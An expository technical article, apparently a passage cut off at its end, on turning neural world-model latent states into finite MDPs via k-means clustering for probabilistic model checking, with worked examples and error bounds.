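# Clustering the latent states of neural world models into finite MDPs for model checking

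## From a trained world model to a model that can be checked

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent improves its choice of actions through trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a robot's workspace. Some agents include a world model, a neural network trained to predict what the environment does next from past observations and actions. Model checking, which was developed to verify software and hardware, explores every possible behaviour of a mathematical model to determine whether the model meets a precisely stated requirement.

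Researchers want to combine world models with model checking because deep reinforcement learning offers little assurance about what a finished agent will do. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that learning guarantees no longer hold once deep networks are used, and that the formal methods that could restore them require an explicit, finite model of the environment. A trained world model does not meet that requirement because it describes each situation by a vector of real numbers, the latent state, and no program can list all such vectors. One remedy is to sort the vectors into a manageable number of groups after training, count how often the system moves from group to group under each action, and check the resulting small model.

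### Environments, policies and latent states

The usual mathematical description of an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward (a number that scores each action). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and running it for some number of steps produces a rollout, a sequence of states and actions.

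Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the discounted return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.997, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.86 of its size. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. A tool that only adds up undiscounted rewards can therefore compute the discounted value if we multiply every transition probability by γ and send the remaining 1 − γ to an extra state that yields no reward.

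In most environments, the agent cannot observe the full state. A picture of a door could come from many places in a building, and the right action may differ between them, so the agent needs some memory of what came before. In a world model, the latent state holds this memory.

DreamerV3 is a convenient example, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of its class. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent state with two parts, h and z. The first is a vector that a recurrent network computes from the previous latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The second is a set of discrete random variables. When an observation xₜ is available, an encoder network samples zₜ from a distribution that depends on hₜ and xₜ. Another network, the dynamics predictor,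 estimates that distribution from hₜ alone, and training brings the two distributions closer. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

The dynamics predictor does not need an observation, so the model can run by itself. It starts from the latent state of a recorded situation. At each step, the policy picks an action, the recurrent network computes the next h, and the predictor samples the next z. Hafner and colleagues train the policy on 16-step imagined rollouts. Rollouts can be longer, but Murphy warns that they tend to become less realistic the further they run from a real starting point, since each step builds on the errors of the last. A safety question about the next 50 steps covers about three times as many steps as the rollouts used to train the policy.

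Although z is discrete, the latent state also includes h, a vector of real numbers, so it is not finite. Hafner and colleagues also mix 1% of uniform noise into every distribution over z to keep training stable, which means that no combination of values ever has probability zero. Asking whether something *can* happen in such a model is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to ask how probable it is.

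### What a probabilistic model checker takes in and returns

Model checkers mostly handle finite or countable state spaces (Abate, 2025, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*). PRISM and Storm are widely used checkers for models with probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), describes the input as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, the transition probabilities, and a labelling function. This function labels each state with the basic statements that hold there, such as "unsafe" or "goal". Storm can generate all this from a short program in a modelling language, but it also accepts a transition matrix and labels built elsewhere, so a clustered world model can be supplied in that form.

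The checker also needs a requirement, which the user writes in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In PRISM's version of it, a typical safety requirement is

`P<=0.01 [ F<=50 "unsafe" ]`

The formula `P<=0.01 [ F<=50 "unsafe" ]` means that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 50 steps is at most 0.01. `P` stands for probability, `F` for "eventually", and `<=50` limits the number of steps. Most safety questions in this field are about a reachability probability, the probability of entering a given set of states at any time or within a set number of steps.

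PRISM returns true or false for this formula. With `P=?` in place of `P<=0.01`, it returns the probability. However, an MDP doesn't specify which actions are taken, so the probability is defined only once a policy chooses them. According to the PRISM manual page *The P operator*, the true-or-false form is a claim about all possible policies. The forms `Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?` return the largest and smallest probability that any policy can produce, and PRISM can also output a policy that attains that value. If a user fixes one policy in advance, the MDP reduces to a Markov chain, and there is one probability to compute.

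The calculation behind a step-bounded formula is short. Write pₖ(s) for the largest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps. It equals 1 if s is unsafe, and p₀(s) equals 0 for every other state. For the rest,

pₖ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · pₖ₋₁(s′)

and fifty rounds of this give the answer. PRISM's *Model checking* describes step-bounded results as exact up to the precision of floating-point arithmetic, while an unbounded query in its example comes with an error of about one in ten million. Those figures concern the arithmetic on the finite model. They carry no information about whether the finite model resembles the environment, which is where nearly all the difficulty lies.

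What Abate calls formal abstraction is an established way to connect a finite model to the original. The analyst constructs the finite model, proves a bound on its distance from the original, tightens the requirement by that bound, and only then runs PRISM or Storm. For example, if the reachability probabilities of the two models are proven to differ by at most 0.004, the analyst must find a probability of at most 0.006 in the finite model to show that the original's is at most 0.01. Clustering also produces a finite model, but without a proven bound on this difference.

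### The clustering procedure

In outline, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run one or more policies, in the environment or inside the world model, and store each latent state with the action taken and the latent state that came next. Store the rewards as well if the finite model is to yield values.
2. Scale the vectors so that no coordinate dominates merely because of its units, or reduce them to fewer dimensions.
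3. Run k-means on the vectors. Each of the k clusters becomes one abstract state.
4. Label each cluster as safe, unsafe or goal.
5. For each cluster c, action a and cluster c′, count the recorded transitions N(c, a, c′). Divide by N(c, a), the number of times that action a occurred in cluster c, to get the estimated probability P̂(c′ | c, a).
6. Pass the abstract states, probabilities and labels to the model checker, with the cluster that contains the starting situation as the initial state.

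CASTLE, a system for control tasks, uses PRISM for the last step.

K-means looks for k centre points, or centroids, that lie close to the data. Its objective, in the notation of EPFL's *k-means*, a course page from the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, is the sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its cluster:

W = Σⱼ Σᵢ∈Cⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

where μⱼ is the mean of cluster Cⱼ. After placing k initial centroids, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It assigns every point to the nearest centroid, then moves every centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it, and it stops when nothing changes. Take the points 0, 1, 9 and 10, with k = 2 and initial centroids at 0 and 1. The first assignment puts 0 alone and 1, 9 and 10 together, so the second centroid moves to 6.67. Now the point 1 lies closer to the first centroid and changes sides. The centroids move to 0.5 and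 9.5, and the algorithm has finished, with W = 1.

Neither step can increase W, so the algorithm always converges, but according to EPFL's page it may converge to a local minimum and miss the best grouping. Different starting centroids can therefore give different clusters, and so different finite models, from the same data. Software such as scikit-learn's *k_means* has options for choosing the starting points and repeating the run. The user chooses the number of clusters.

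A more serious problem than the local minima is that the objective W depends only on the positions of the latent vectors, and not on the actions, successor states, rewards or safety labels. Two vectors can lie close together even though the situations they encode develop quite differently.

Suppose the rollouts contain 40 visits to cluster 1 under the action "left", of which 30 lead to cluster 2 and 10 to cluster 3. The finite model's estimated transition probabilities are then P̂(2 | 1, left) = 30/40 = 0.75 and P̂(3 | 1, left) = 10/40 = 0.25. Suppose also that cluster 3 is unsafe, that cluster 2 always leads back to cluster 1, and that "left" is the only action. Starting from cluster 1, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0.25 within one step and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375 within three. Fifty steps allow up to 25 transitions from cluster 1, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.75²⁵,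 or about 0.999.

The way transitions are counted affects what the checker's answer means. If "right" never occurred in cluster 1, then N(1, right) is zero and the division is impossible. Volk and colleagues define an MDP so that a state may lack some actions, so the analyst would naturally omit "right" from that cluster. But `Pmax=?` then ranges only over policies built from actions that the rollouts tried, so an untested dangerous action does not raise the answer. States in which an episode ends need a transition back to themselves with probability one, as in Volk and colleagues' running example of a board game. The analyst must also group continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, before counting them. To check only one trained policy, the analyst can ignore the actions and count N(c, c′), which gives a Markov chain.

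### What the analyst has to choose

The procedure looks mechanical, yet it leaves several decisions open, and the finite model depends on all of them.

One choice is which features to cluster. For a Dreamer-type model, these could be h, z, both together, or a reduced version. Principal component analysis, a common reduction method, keeps the directions along which the data vary most, so it can discard a detail that varies little but determines whether a collision follows. The choice of distance raises a similar problem. K-means uses squared Euclidean distance, so if one coordinate ranges over 100 units and another over 1, a full-range difference in the first counts 10,000 times as much as one in the second. Rescaling removes this imbalance but weights the coordinates equally, even if some matter more than others.

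Increasing the number of clusters, k, usually makes the latent states within each cluster more alike. But it also spreads the same rollouts over more abstract states, so each frequency is estimated from fewer visits. The minimum of W can't be used to choose k, because it keeps falling as k grows and reaches zero when every distinct point has its own cluster.

When a cluster contains both safe and unsafe latent states, the analyst must decide whether to label the corresponding abstract state "unsafe". If 6 of a cluster's 200 latent states are unsafe, a majority vote labels the whole cluster safe, and the model no longer records those 6 as unsafe. A more cautious rule labels a cluster unsafe if it has any unsafe member. Here that rule would count 194 safe states as unsafe, which may push the computed probability of failure so high that it is useless. The analyst can also cluster the safe and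 unsafe vectors separately. Each cluster then contains only one kind of state in the collected data, though a new latent state may still be nearest to a centroid of the wrong kind.

K-means is the usual clustering method, but alternatives include Gaussian mixture models and hierarchical clustering. A Gaussian mixture model gives each cluster its own centre, spread and orientation, and gives each point a probability of belonging to each cluster, such as 0.7 for one and 0.3 for another. The analyst must then either assign each point to its most probable cluster or count fractions of a transition. Hierarchical clustering, in its common bottom-up form, starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. This produces a tree that the analyst can cut at any level, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be fixed beforehand, but the tree has no rule for placing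 new points.

Fixed grids divide every coordinate into intervals without using the data. This can produce too many cells, since ten intervals in each of six dimensions make a million, and latent vectors generally have far more than six dimensions. The advantage of a grid is that the maximum distance between two points in the same cell is known. K-means gives no such maximum for states outside the sample, because the regions around its outermost centroids are unbounded. Formal proofs tend to need this maximum, which is one reason they more often start from grids.

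### Where errors enter

The world model is learned from the environment, and the finite model is derived from the world model. The model checker examines only the finite model, but the question is usually about the environment.

| Error | How it arises | Link it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| World-model error | The trained network predicts something other than what the environment does | Environment to world model |
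| Aggregation error | One abstract state stands for latent states that behave differently | World model to finite model |
| Counting error | Frequencies from finitely many rollouts stand in for probabilities | World model to finite model |
| Wrong labels | A cluster mixes safe and unsafe latent states under a single label | World model to finite model, even where every transition probability is right |

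The table assumes that the rollouts come from inside the world model. If the analyst instead runs the policy in the real environment and uses the network only to encode observations, the counts reflect real transitions and do not depend on the network's predictions. The encoder may still give nearly the same vector to different situations, which clustering cannot then separate. Labels can be more reliable with real rollouts, since the analyst can often read collisions directly from a simulator. For an imagined rollout, someone has to judge safety from the network's output, and a mistake there also breaks the first link.

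Counting error comes from estimating transition probabilities from a limited number of visits. If the risk is the same at every step, a probability of 0.01 over 50 steps corresponds to about 0.0002 per step, or one transition in 5,000. In 40 visits to a cluster, the most likely count of such transitions is zero, and a single one would give an estimate of 1/40, more than a hundred times too high. More rollouts reduce this error.

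They do not remove aggregation error. P̂(c′ | c, a) is an average over all the latent states in cluster c, weighted by how often the rollouts visit each one. A different policy or starting point can change these weights and therefore the probabilities, which is the main reason the error is hard to bound in general.

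## A ten-cell corridor worked by hand

This invented ten-cell corridor is small enough to solve exactly and shows most of what can go wrong with clustering. The cells are numbered 1 to 10. At each step the agent moves to the next cell, and from cell 10 it returns to cell 1. It has no choices, and nothing is random. Cells 1–5 form cluster A and cells 6–10 form cluster B.

We know every transition, so there is no world-model error. A long rollout visits all ten cells equally often, so there is no counting error either. Any difference between the corridor and its finite model is aggregation error.

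### What the finite model keeps and what it loses

In 1,000 trips around the loop, the agent makes 5,000 moves from cells in A. Of these, 4,000 end in A and 1,000 (the ones from cell 5) end in B. The finite model therefore has P̂(A | A) = 0.8 and P̂(B | A) = 0.2. By symmetry, an agent in B stays with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2.

This model gets the long-run averages right. The real agent spends half its time in each cluster. In the finite model, the long-run share x of time in A must satisfy x = 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x), which gives x = 0.5. If every step in B earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.5 per step for both the real agent and the model.

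The agreement would hold even if the loop were not symmetric. Write d(s) for the share of time that a long rollout spends in state s, and D(c) for the total share of cluster c. Counting gives P̂(c′ | c) as the average of P(c′ | s) over the members of c, weighted by d(s)/D(c). Multiplying by D(c) and summing over all clusters gives the sum of d(s) · P(c′ | s) over all states, which is D(c′). One step of the finite model thus leaves the shares D unchanged, so they are also its long-run shares, provided no other set of shares is left unchanged. Comparing how often each cluster occurs will therefore show agreement even when the clustered model is poor in other ways.

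The reachability probabilities are much less accurate. From cell 1 the agent needs exactly five steps to reach cell 6, so its chance of entering B is 0 within three steps and 1 within five. The finite model records only that the agent is in A, where it stays with probability 0.8 at every step, so it gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 for three steps and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672 for five. If B were unsafe, the three-step result would be a false alarm, and the five-step result would understate the risk by about a third.

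Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, identify the assumption behind this. A finite model divides the probability of being in a cluster among its members in fixed proportions, whereas the true proportions generally change over time. Here the agent is certain to be in cell 1 at the start and in cell 2 one step later, but the finite model treats all five cells as equally likely both times. The sequence of clusters is not Markov, because the chance of leaving A depends on how long the agent has been there. Counting transitions over longer time lags can reveal this. An agent that starts in A is always in B five steps later, but multiplying out the one-step probabilities gives only a 0.46 probability of being in B.

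The values show a similar pattern. With a discount of 0.9, an agent in cell 6 collects five rewards, then none for five steps, and then repeats the cycle:

V(6) = (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 4.095 / 0.651 = 6.29

Each cell further back from cell 6 is worth 0.9 times as much, so the values in A run from 5.66 in cell 5 down to 3.71 in cell 1. The finite model has just two values, which satisfy

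v(A) = 0.9 · (0.8 v(A) + 0.2 v(B))

v(B) = 1 + 0.9 · (0.2 v(A) + 0.8 v(B))

and the solution is v(A) = 3.91 and v(B) = 6.09.

| Quantity | Corridor | Finite model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of time in B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long-run average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value averaged over all cells | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of reaching B from cell 1 within 3 steps | 0 | 0.488 |
| Chance of reaching B from cell 1 within 5 steps | 1 | 0.672 |
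| Values in A | 3.71 to 5.66 | 3.91 |
| Values in B | 4.34 to 6.29 | 6.09 |

The value averaged over all cells is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, or 0.5/0.1 = 5, so it must be the same in the finite model and the corridor. The value of a single cluster can differ, and the finite model gives A a value of 3.91 when the true values in A average 4.63. The model overstates the difference between the clusters because in it an agent in B spends 5 more steps there on average, counting the present one, while an agent in a randomly chosen cell of the real B has an average of only 3. The model also ranks every cell of B above every cell of A, although cell 10 (4.34) is worth less than cell 5 (5.66).

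### What the counts converge to

The 0.2 in the corridor is an average of four zeros and a one, and any clustered model contains averages of this kind. Let N(s, a) be the number of times that the rollouts take action a in latent state s, and N(s, a, c′) the number of those occasions that lead to cluster c′. The counted frequency for a cluster c is then

P̂(c′ | c, a) = Σ [N(s, a) / N(c, a)] · [N(s, a, c′) / N(s, a)]

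where the sum runs over the visited latent states in c. As the rollouts accumulate, the second fraction approaches P(c′ | s, a), the true probability of moving from s to the cluster c′. The first approaches the visitation weight w(s | c, a), the share of state s among all the occasions on which the rollouts took action a in cluster c. The limit is

P̂(c′ | c, a) → Σ w(s | c, a) · P(c′ | s, a)

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy that produced the rollouts picks action a in state s, and let d(s) again be the share of time spent in s. Then w(s | c, a) is proportional to d(s) · π(a | s), so the weights depend on the cluster, the action and that policy.

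Latent vectors are continuous and rarely occur twice, so in practice nobody can compute the two fractions separately. The limit still holds, with an integral in place of the sum. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves a version for an agent whose state is its entire history, which never repeats. The counts over groups of histories converge to a weighted average of this form under weak conditions. For example, it is enough for the process to be stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and ergodic (one long run is representative of all runs).

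The same corridor can give very different values of P̂(B | A), depending on how the rollouts weight the cells of A. One long rollout gives each cell a weight of 0.2, so P̂(B | A) tends to 0.2 · (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 0.2. If every rollout starts in cell 1 and stops after four moves, cell 5 gets no weight and P̂(B | A) is 0, so a model checker would report that B cannot be reached. If every rollout starts in cell 4 and stops after two moves, P̂(B | A) is 0.5.

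*An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows how quickly the counts approach the average. The usual formulas for sampling error assume independent samples, and clustering can destroy that independence. In the paper's example, cluster A contains states 1 and 2, while B and C contain one state each. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and state 2 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise lead to C. B leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. Starting in state 1, the first exit from A goes to B with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52. If the exits were independent, both would go to B with probability 0.6 · 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, because an exit to B returns the system to state 1, which is more likely than state 2 to lead to B again.

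Starre and colleagues solve this problem with an inequality for weakly dependent samples. If the finite model has K abstract states and the rollouts contain N visits to a cluster under one action, the absolute differences between the counted frequencies and the weighted average add up to ε or more with probability at most 2ᴷ · e^(−Nε²/8). With two clusters, about 3,500 visits keep the total below 0.1 with 95% confidence. With 100 clusters, the same guarantee requires nearly 58,000 visits per cluster and action.

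Counting error therefore has a formal bound, though it requires many rollouts. The bound guarantees only that the counts are close to the weighted average for the states the rollouts happened to visit, not that any state in the cluster behaves like that average.

### When the counts rank the actions wrongly

Because the weights depend on the action, the counts can make the wrong action look better. In another invented example, a cluster in a driving model contains two latent states, one near an obstacle and one far from it. The table gives the probability of a crash.

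| | Near | Far | Counted for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Coast | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Braking is safer in both states. But suppose the logged policy brakes only when near. All the recorded braking then comes from the near state and all the coasting from the far state, so w(near | brake) = 1 and w(far | coast) = 1. The count-based estimates converge to 0.30 for braking and 0.01 for coasting. More data from the same policy would only make these estimates more precise.

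Suppose the car is near the obstacle on half of its visits to this cluster. For the query `Pmin=?`, which computes the smallest crash probability, a model checker returns 0.01, with coasting as the best action. But a car that always coasts crashes with probability 0.5 · 0.90 + 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.455, compared with 0.15 for one that always brakes. The query `Pmax=?` should return the highest crash probability under any policy, but it returns 0.30, which is lower than the 0.455 for constant coasting.

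The reversal disappears if the weights are the same for every action. A logged policy that brakes at random, with the same probability near and far, would produce count-based estimates of 0.15 and 0.455, in the right order. Some of the theory assumes such weights. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives each original state a single weight that does not depend on the action, so an action that is safer in every member of a cluster is also safer on average. Transition counts produce action-independent weights only if the data are collected in a way that ensures it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, a survey by Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, describes an algorithm by Ortner that merges states only if they have similar numbers of samples. It also describes his example showing that good performance requires similar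 numbers for all actions.

In the braking example, the log contains no braking in the far state, and this gap is visible as long as the two states are kept separate. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that clustering can lead to poor coverage even when the original data have no such gap. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between how often a new policy visits a state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the log. In one of their constructions, with two actions, this ratio grows no faster than the cube of the number of steps H, but the corresponding ratio for the aggregated transitions, which are averages weighted by the logged data, grows exponentially in H. The amount of data needed to evaluate the new policy also grows exponentially in the worst case, even if the log consists of complete rollouts from one policy. They group states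 that the available value functions cannot distinguish, which k-means does not necessarily do, but their result still means that good coverage of the latent space does not guarantee good coverage after clustering.

### A bound on the reachability error

If all members of a cluster behave alike, the finite model's results are provably close to the true ones. Suppose the system has no actions and every cluster is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. For a latent state s in cluster c, let P(· | s) be the true distribution over the next cluster and P̂(· | c) the distribution estimated from counts. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two over all clusters and their states. Then the true probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps differs from the finite model's by at most H · ε.

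The proof goes one step at a time. Write qₖ(s) for the true probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s, and pₖ(c) for the finite model's probability from c. For k = 0 the two agree, since both are 1 in unsafe clusters and 0 elsewhere. Now assume that they differ by at most (k − 1) · ε for k − 1 steps. If s is unsafe, both probabilities are 1. If s is safe, we can split the difference for k steps into two parts:

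qₖ(s) − pₖ(c) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s) · [qₖ₋₁(s′) − pₖ₋₁(c(s′))] + Σ_c′ [P(c′ | s) − P̂(c′ | c)] · pₖ₋₁(c′)

Here c(s′) is the cluster that contains s′. The first sum is an average of differences that are each at most (k − 1) · ε, so it is also at most (k − 1) · ε. In the second sum, pₖ₋₁ lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when pₖ₋₁ equals 1 for exactly those clusters to which P gives more probability than P̂ does. It then equals the total variation distance, which is at most ε. By the same reasoning, the second sum is at least −ε. The two sums together are therefore at most k · ε, and repeating the step H times proves the claim. The argument also works for the largest or smallest probability over all policies, provided that ε bounds the total variation distance for every action.

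In the corridor, cell 5 moves to B with probability 1, but the probability estimated from counts is 0.2, so ε is the distance between them, 0.8. The bound is exact for one step from cell 5. For two steps it is 1.6, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

Choosing a better number than 0.2 would not help much. Cell 4 never crosses into B and cell 5 always does, so any single probability for cluster A is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Dividing the loop into smaller cells does not help either. With 1,000 cells, still in two clusters and moving one cell per step, P̂(B | A) falls to 0.002 and ε rises to 0.998.

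This happens even though the dynamics are very smooth. Neighbouring cells lead to neighbouring cells, and two agents on the loop always stay the same distance apart. But cell 4 leads to cell 5 and cell 5 leads to cell 6, and a cluster border separates cells 5 and 6. A small displacement can therefore change the next cluster, so a guarantee that nearby latent states have nearby successors does not bound ε. Random noise that spreads the successors smoothly across the border makes this change gradual, and some formal proofs rely on that.

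A sharper argument gives the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ instead of H · ε. If the true system and the finite model run side by side and move to the same cluster whenever the two distributions allow it, they move to different clusters with probability at most ε at each step. For three steps of the corridor this gives 0.992, which is below 1 but no more useful. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) derives a bound for continuous-time systems that also approaches 1 as the time limit grows. This happens because the bound uses the largest possible error throughout, even for runs that have already reached the goal and can no longer add to the error.

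The bound of Michel and Siegle avoids part of this pessimism. It adds an initial error to an error for each step. The initial error accounts for a starting distribution that differs from the visitation weights within its cluster, and the step error is measured for the weighted cluster as a whole. For the probability of reaching B within three steps, if the agent starts in a random cell of A, the initial error is zero and the bound is 0.39. The true probability is 0.6 (cells 3, 4 and 5 are close enough) and the finite model gives 0.488, so the actual error is 0.112. If the agent starts in cell 1, the initial error alone is 0.8, and the total exceeds 1. The finite model is therefore a reasonable guide for an agent starting in a random cell of A but a poor one for an agent starting in a particular cell, which is the usual case in safety questions.

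Only ε = 0 removes the error. A grouping with ε = 0 is a probabilistic bisimulation, meaning that states in the same group have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Mohagheghi and Salehi (2023), in *Improving Probabilistic Bisimulation for MDPs Using Machine Learning*, note that such states satisfy the same reachability properties, with or without a step limit. They also describe the standard algorithm, which starts from a coarse partition and keeps splitting any group whose members differ in their probability of entering some other group. In the corridor, it would first separate cell 5 from cells 1–4, because only cell 5 moves to B. It would then separate cell 4, because only cell 4 moves to the new group {5}. This would continue until every cell is its own group, so an exact model of this corridor is no smaller than the corridor.

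Exact equality is also fragile. Spork, Baier and colleagues point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) that an arbitrarily small change in one transition probability can make two equivalent states inequivalent. Since a neural network hardly ever assigns exactly the same probabilities to two latent states, a clustered world model has to tolerate some ε > 0. The H-step bound requires ε to be at most 0.00008 to keep the reachability error below 0.004 over 50 steps.

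Transition counts cannot show whether a clustering meets that requirement. The definition of ε uses the largest distance over all members of a cluster, including those that no rollout visited, and a latent state that occurs once in the data gives only one outcome, too little to estimate its transition distribution. With a stochastic world model, an analyst can sample repeatedly from the same latent state and use the samples to measure an error bound, but the counting procedure does not include this step.

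### A bound on the values

The error in the finite model's values has a well-known bound that does not involve transition probabilities. If δ is the largest difference between the true values of two states in the same cluster, the finite model's values are wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ). Li and Bertsekas (2025), in *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, trace this result to a 1996 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy and extend it to schemes in which a state can belong partly to several clusters.

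To prove the bound for a fixed policy, let m be the largest error in the finite model's values. A cluster's value v(c) is its average reward plus γ times the average of v over the next clusters. The average true value of the cluster's states is the same average reward plus γ times the average true value of the next states. Since v is off by at most m everywhere, v(c) differs from the cluster's average true value by at most γ · m. Each state's true value differs from that average by at most δ, so m ≤ δ + γ · m, which gives m ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

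In the corridor, δ is 5.66 − 3.71 = 1.95, and the bound is 19.5. Every value in this system lies between 0 and 10, so the bound is uninformative here too. The largest actual error is 1.75, in cells 5 and 10. Li and Bertsekas call the bound conservative and say it can be quite poor.

Their version for optimal values assumes that the controller in the aggregate problem sees the original state before it acts, so it can brake when near and coast when far. A clustered MDP does not meet this condition, because its policy assigns one action to the whole cluster. The results that apply here use action values, meaning the return from taking a given action now and acting optimally afterwards. Abel and colleagues prove that if each action's values differ by at most δ within each cluster, the policy computed from the finite model loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ)² when it runs in the original system. Hutter obtains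 the same bound with weights that may depend on the action, as counted weights do.

Hutter's theorem does not require the sequence of clusters to be Markov, even approximately. In principle, an analyst could group very different situations together and still find a good policy, provided their optimal action values agree. But the analyst would have to know those values first, and Hutter concedes that anyone who knew them would already have the optimal policy. The requirement is also strict, since with γ = 0.9 and values up to 10, action values must agree to within 0.005 to guarantee a loss below 1. In the braking example, the crash probabilities for coasting differ by 0.89 within one cluster, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

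Other bounds rely instead on the states in a cluster having similar rewards and transition probabilities. Abel and colleagues prove one that grows with the number of original states, which makes it useless for a continuous latent space. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) improves it. In the form that Starre and colleagues quote, the loss is at most 2η · (1 + γ(K − 1))/(1 − γ)², where K is the number of abstract states and η is the largest difference within a cluster in any reward or any probability of moving to a given cluster. With 200 clusters, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, the bound is about 3,960. This is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no policy can then lose more than 100.

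These figures overstate the typical loss, but large losses are possible. For any η between 0 and 1, Taïga and colleagues also construct a small MDP in which the cluster's policy loses η/(1 − γ) in one of the states. With γ = 0.99, a difference of η = 0.01 within a cluster can therefore reduce the value of a state by 1.

### What k-means controls

All of these bounds start from a worst case over the members of a cluster, either in their transitions or in their values. The k-means objective W is the sum of squared distances to the centroids, so a few badly placed vectors barely affect it. Suppose that 1,000 latent vectors lie on a line, 495 of them at 0, 495 at 1 and 10 at 3. With k = 2, putting the ten distant vectors in their own cluster gives W = 247.5, because the two large groups share a centroid. Merging the ten with the group at 1 gives W = 39.2, so minimizing W favors the merge, even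 though the ten are twice as far from 1 as the group at 0 is. The average squared distance to the centroid is then only 0.04, but the ten vectors lie almost 2 units from theirs.

If those ten vectors are the moments just before a collision, their true probability of colliding at the next step may be 1. Their cluster has 505 members, and if the others never collide, its counted probability is 10/505, or about 0.02. The distance ε for this cluster is then about 0.98. Such situations are usually rare in rollouts from a competent policy, so merging them with other states adds little to the k-means error.

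Limiting the largest distance within a cluster would handle these vectors but not the corridor, where neighbouring cells 4 and 5 behave differently. Distance in the latent space needs to reflect differences in behaviour. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) tested this by using k-median, a relative of k-means, to form between 1 and 200 clusters under several distance measures, then comparing the action values computed from the clusters with the optimal ones. Distances that did not track the optimal action values well gave poor clusters.

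Training a world model does not ensure that Euclidean distance between latent vectors is a good measure in this sense. Suppose a trained model has latent vector z, and M is an invertible matrix. We can change the encoder to output Mz instead of z, make every network that reads the latent vector first multiply it by M⁻¹, and make the dynamics network also multiply its output by M. The new model predicts exactly the same observations, rewards and transitions as the old one, but the distances between latent vectors have changed, and k-means depends on those distances.

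The four vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1) show the effect. With k = 2, k-means groups them by their first coordinate, since this gives W = 1 and grouping by the second gives W = 9. If M multiplies the second coordinate by 10, grouping by the first gives W = 100 and grouping by the second still gives 9, so k-means groups by the second instead. Suppose that a collision follows exactly when the second coordinate is not zero, and that the four vectors occur equally often. Although the two world models make identical predictions, the first finite model gives both clusters a collision probability of 0.5, while the second correctly gives one cluster 0 and the other 1.

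Scaling each coordinate to the same spread before clustering undoes this M, but not one that mixes coordinates. Whitening, which also removes the correlations between coordinates, makes the clustering independent of any invertible M. Both methods give irrelevant directions as much weight as important ones. Networks can also undo many nonlinear distortions of the latent space, and whitening does not correct for those.

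## Recurrent classifiers turned into Markov chains

Researchers were extracting finite models from recurrent neural networks long before Dreamer-type world models existed. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector after each symbol. The literature on these networks calls this vector a hidden state, but it is a latent state in the sense used so far, like the vector h in DreamerV3. A recurrent classifier turns its final latent state into a label, such as "valid" or "invalid".

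### Automata from trained networks

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether strings of 0s and 1s obeyed a regular grammar (*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*). A grammar is regular if a deterministic finite automaton can check whether a string obeys it. The automaton has finitely many states, moves from its current state to exactly one next state on each symbol, and accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. They aimed to recover this automaton from the trained network.

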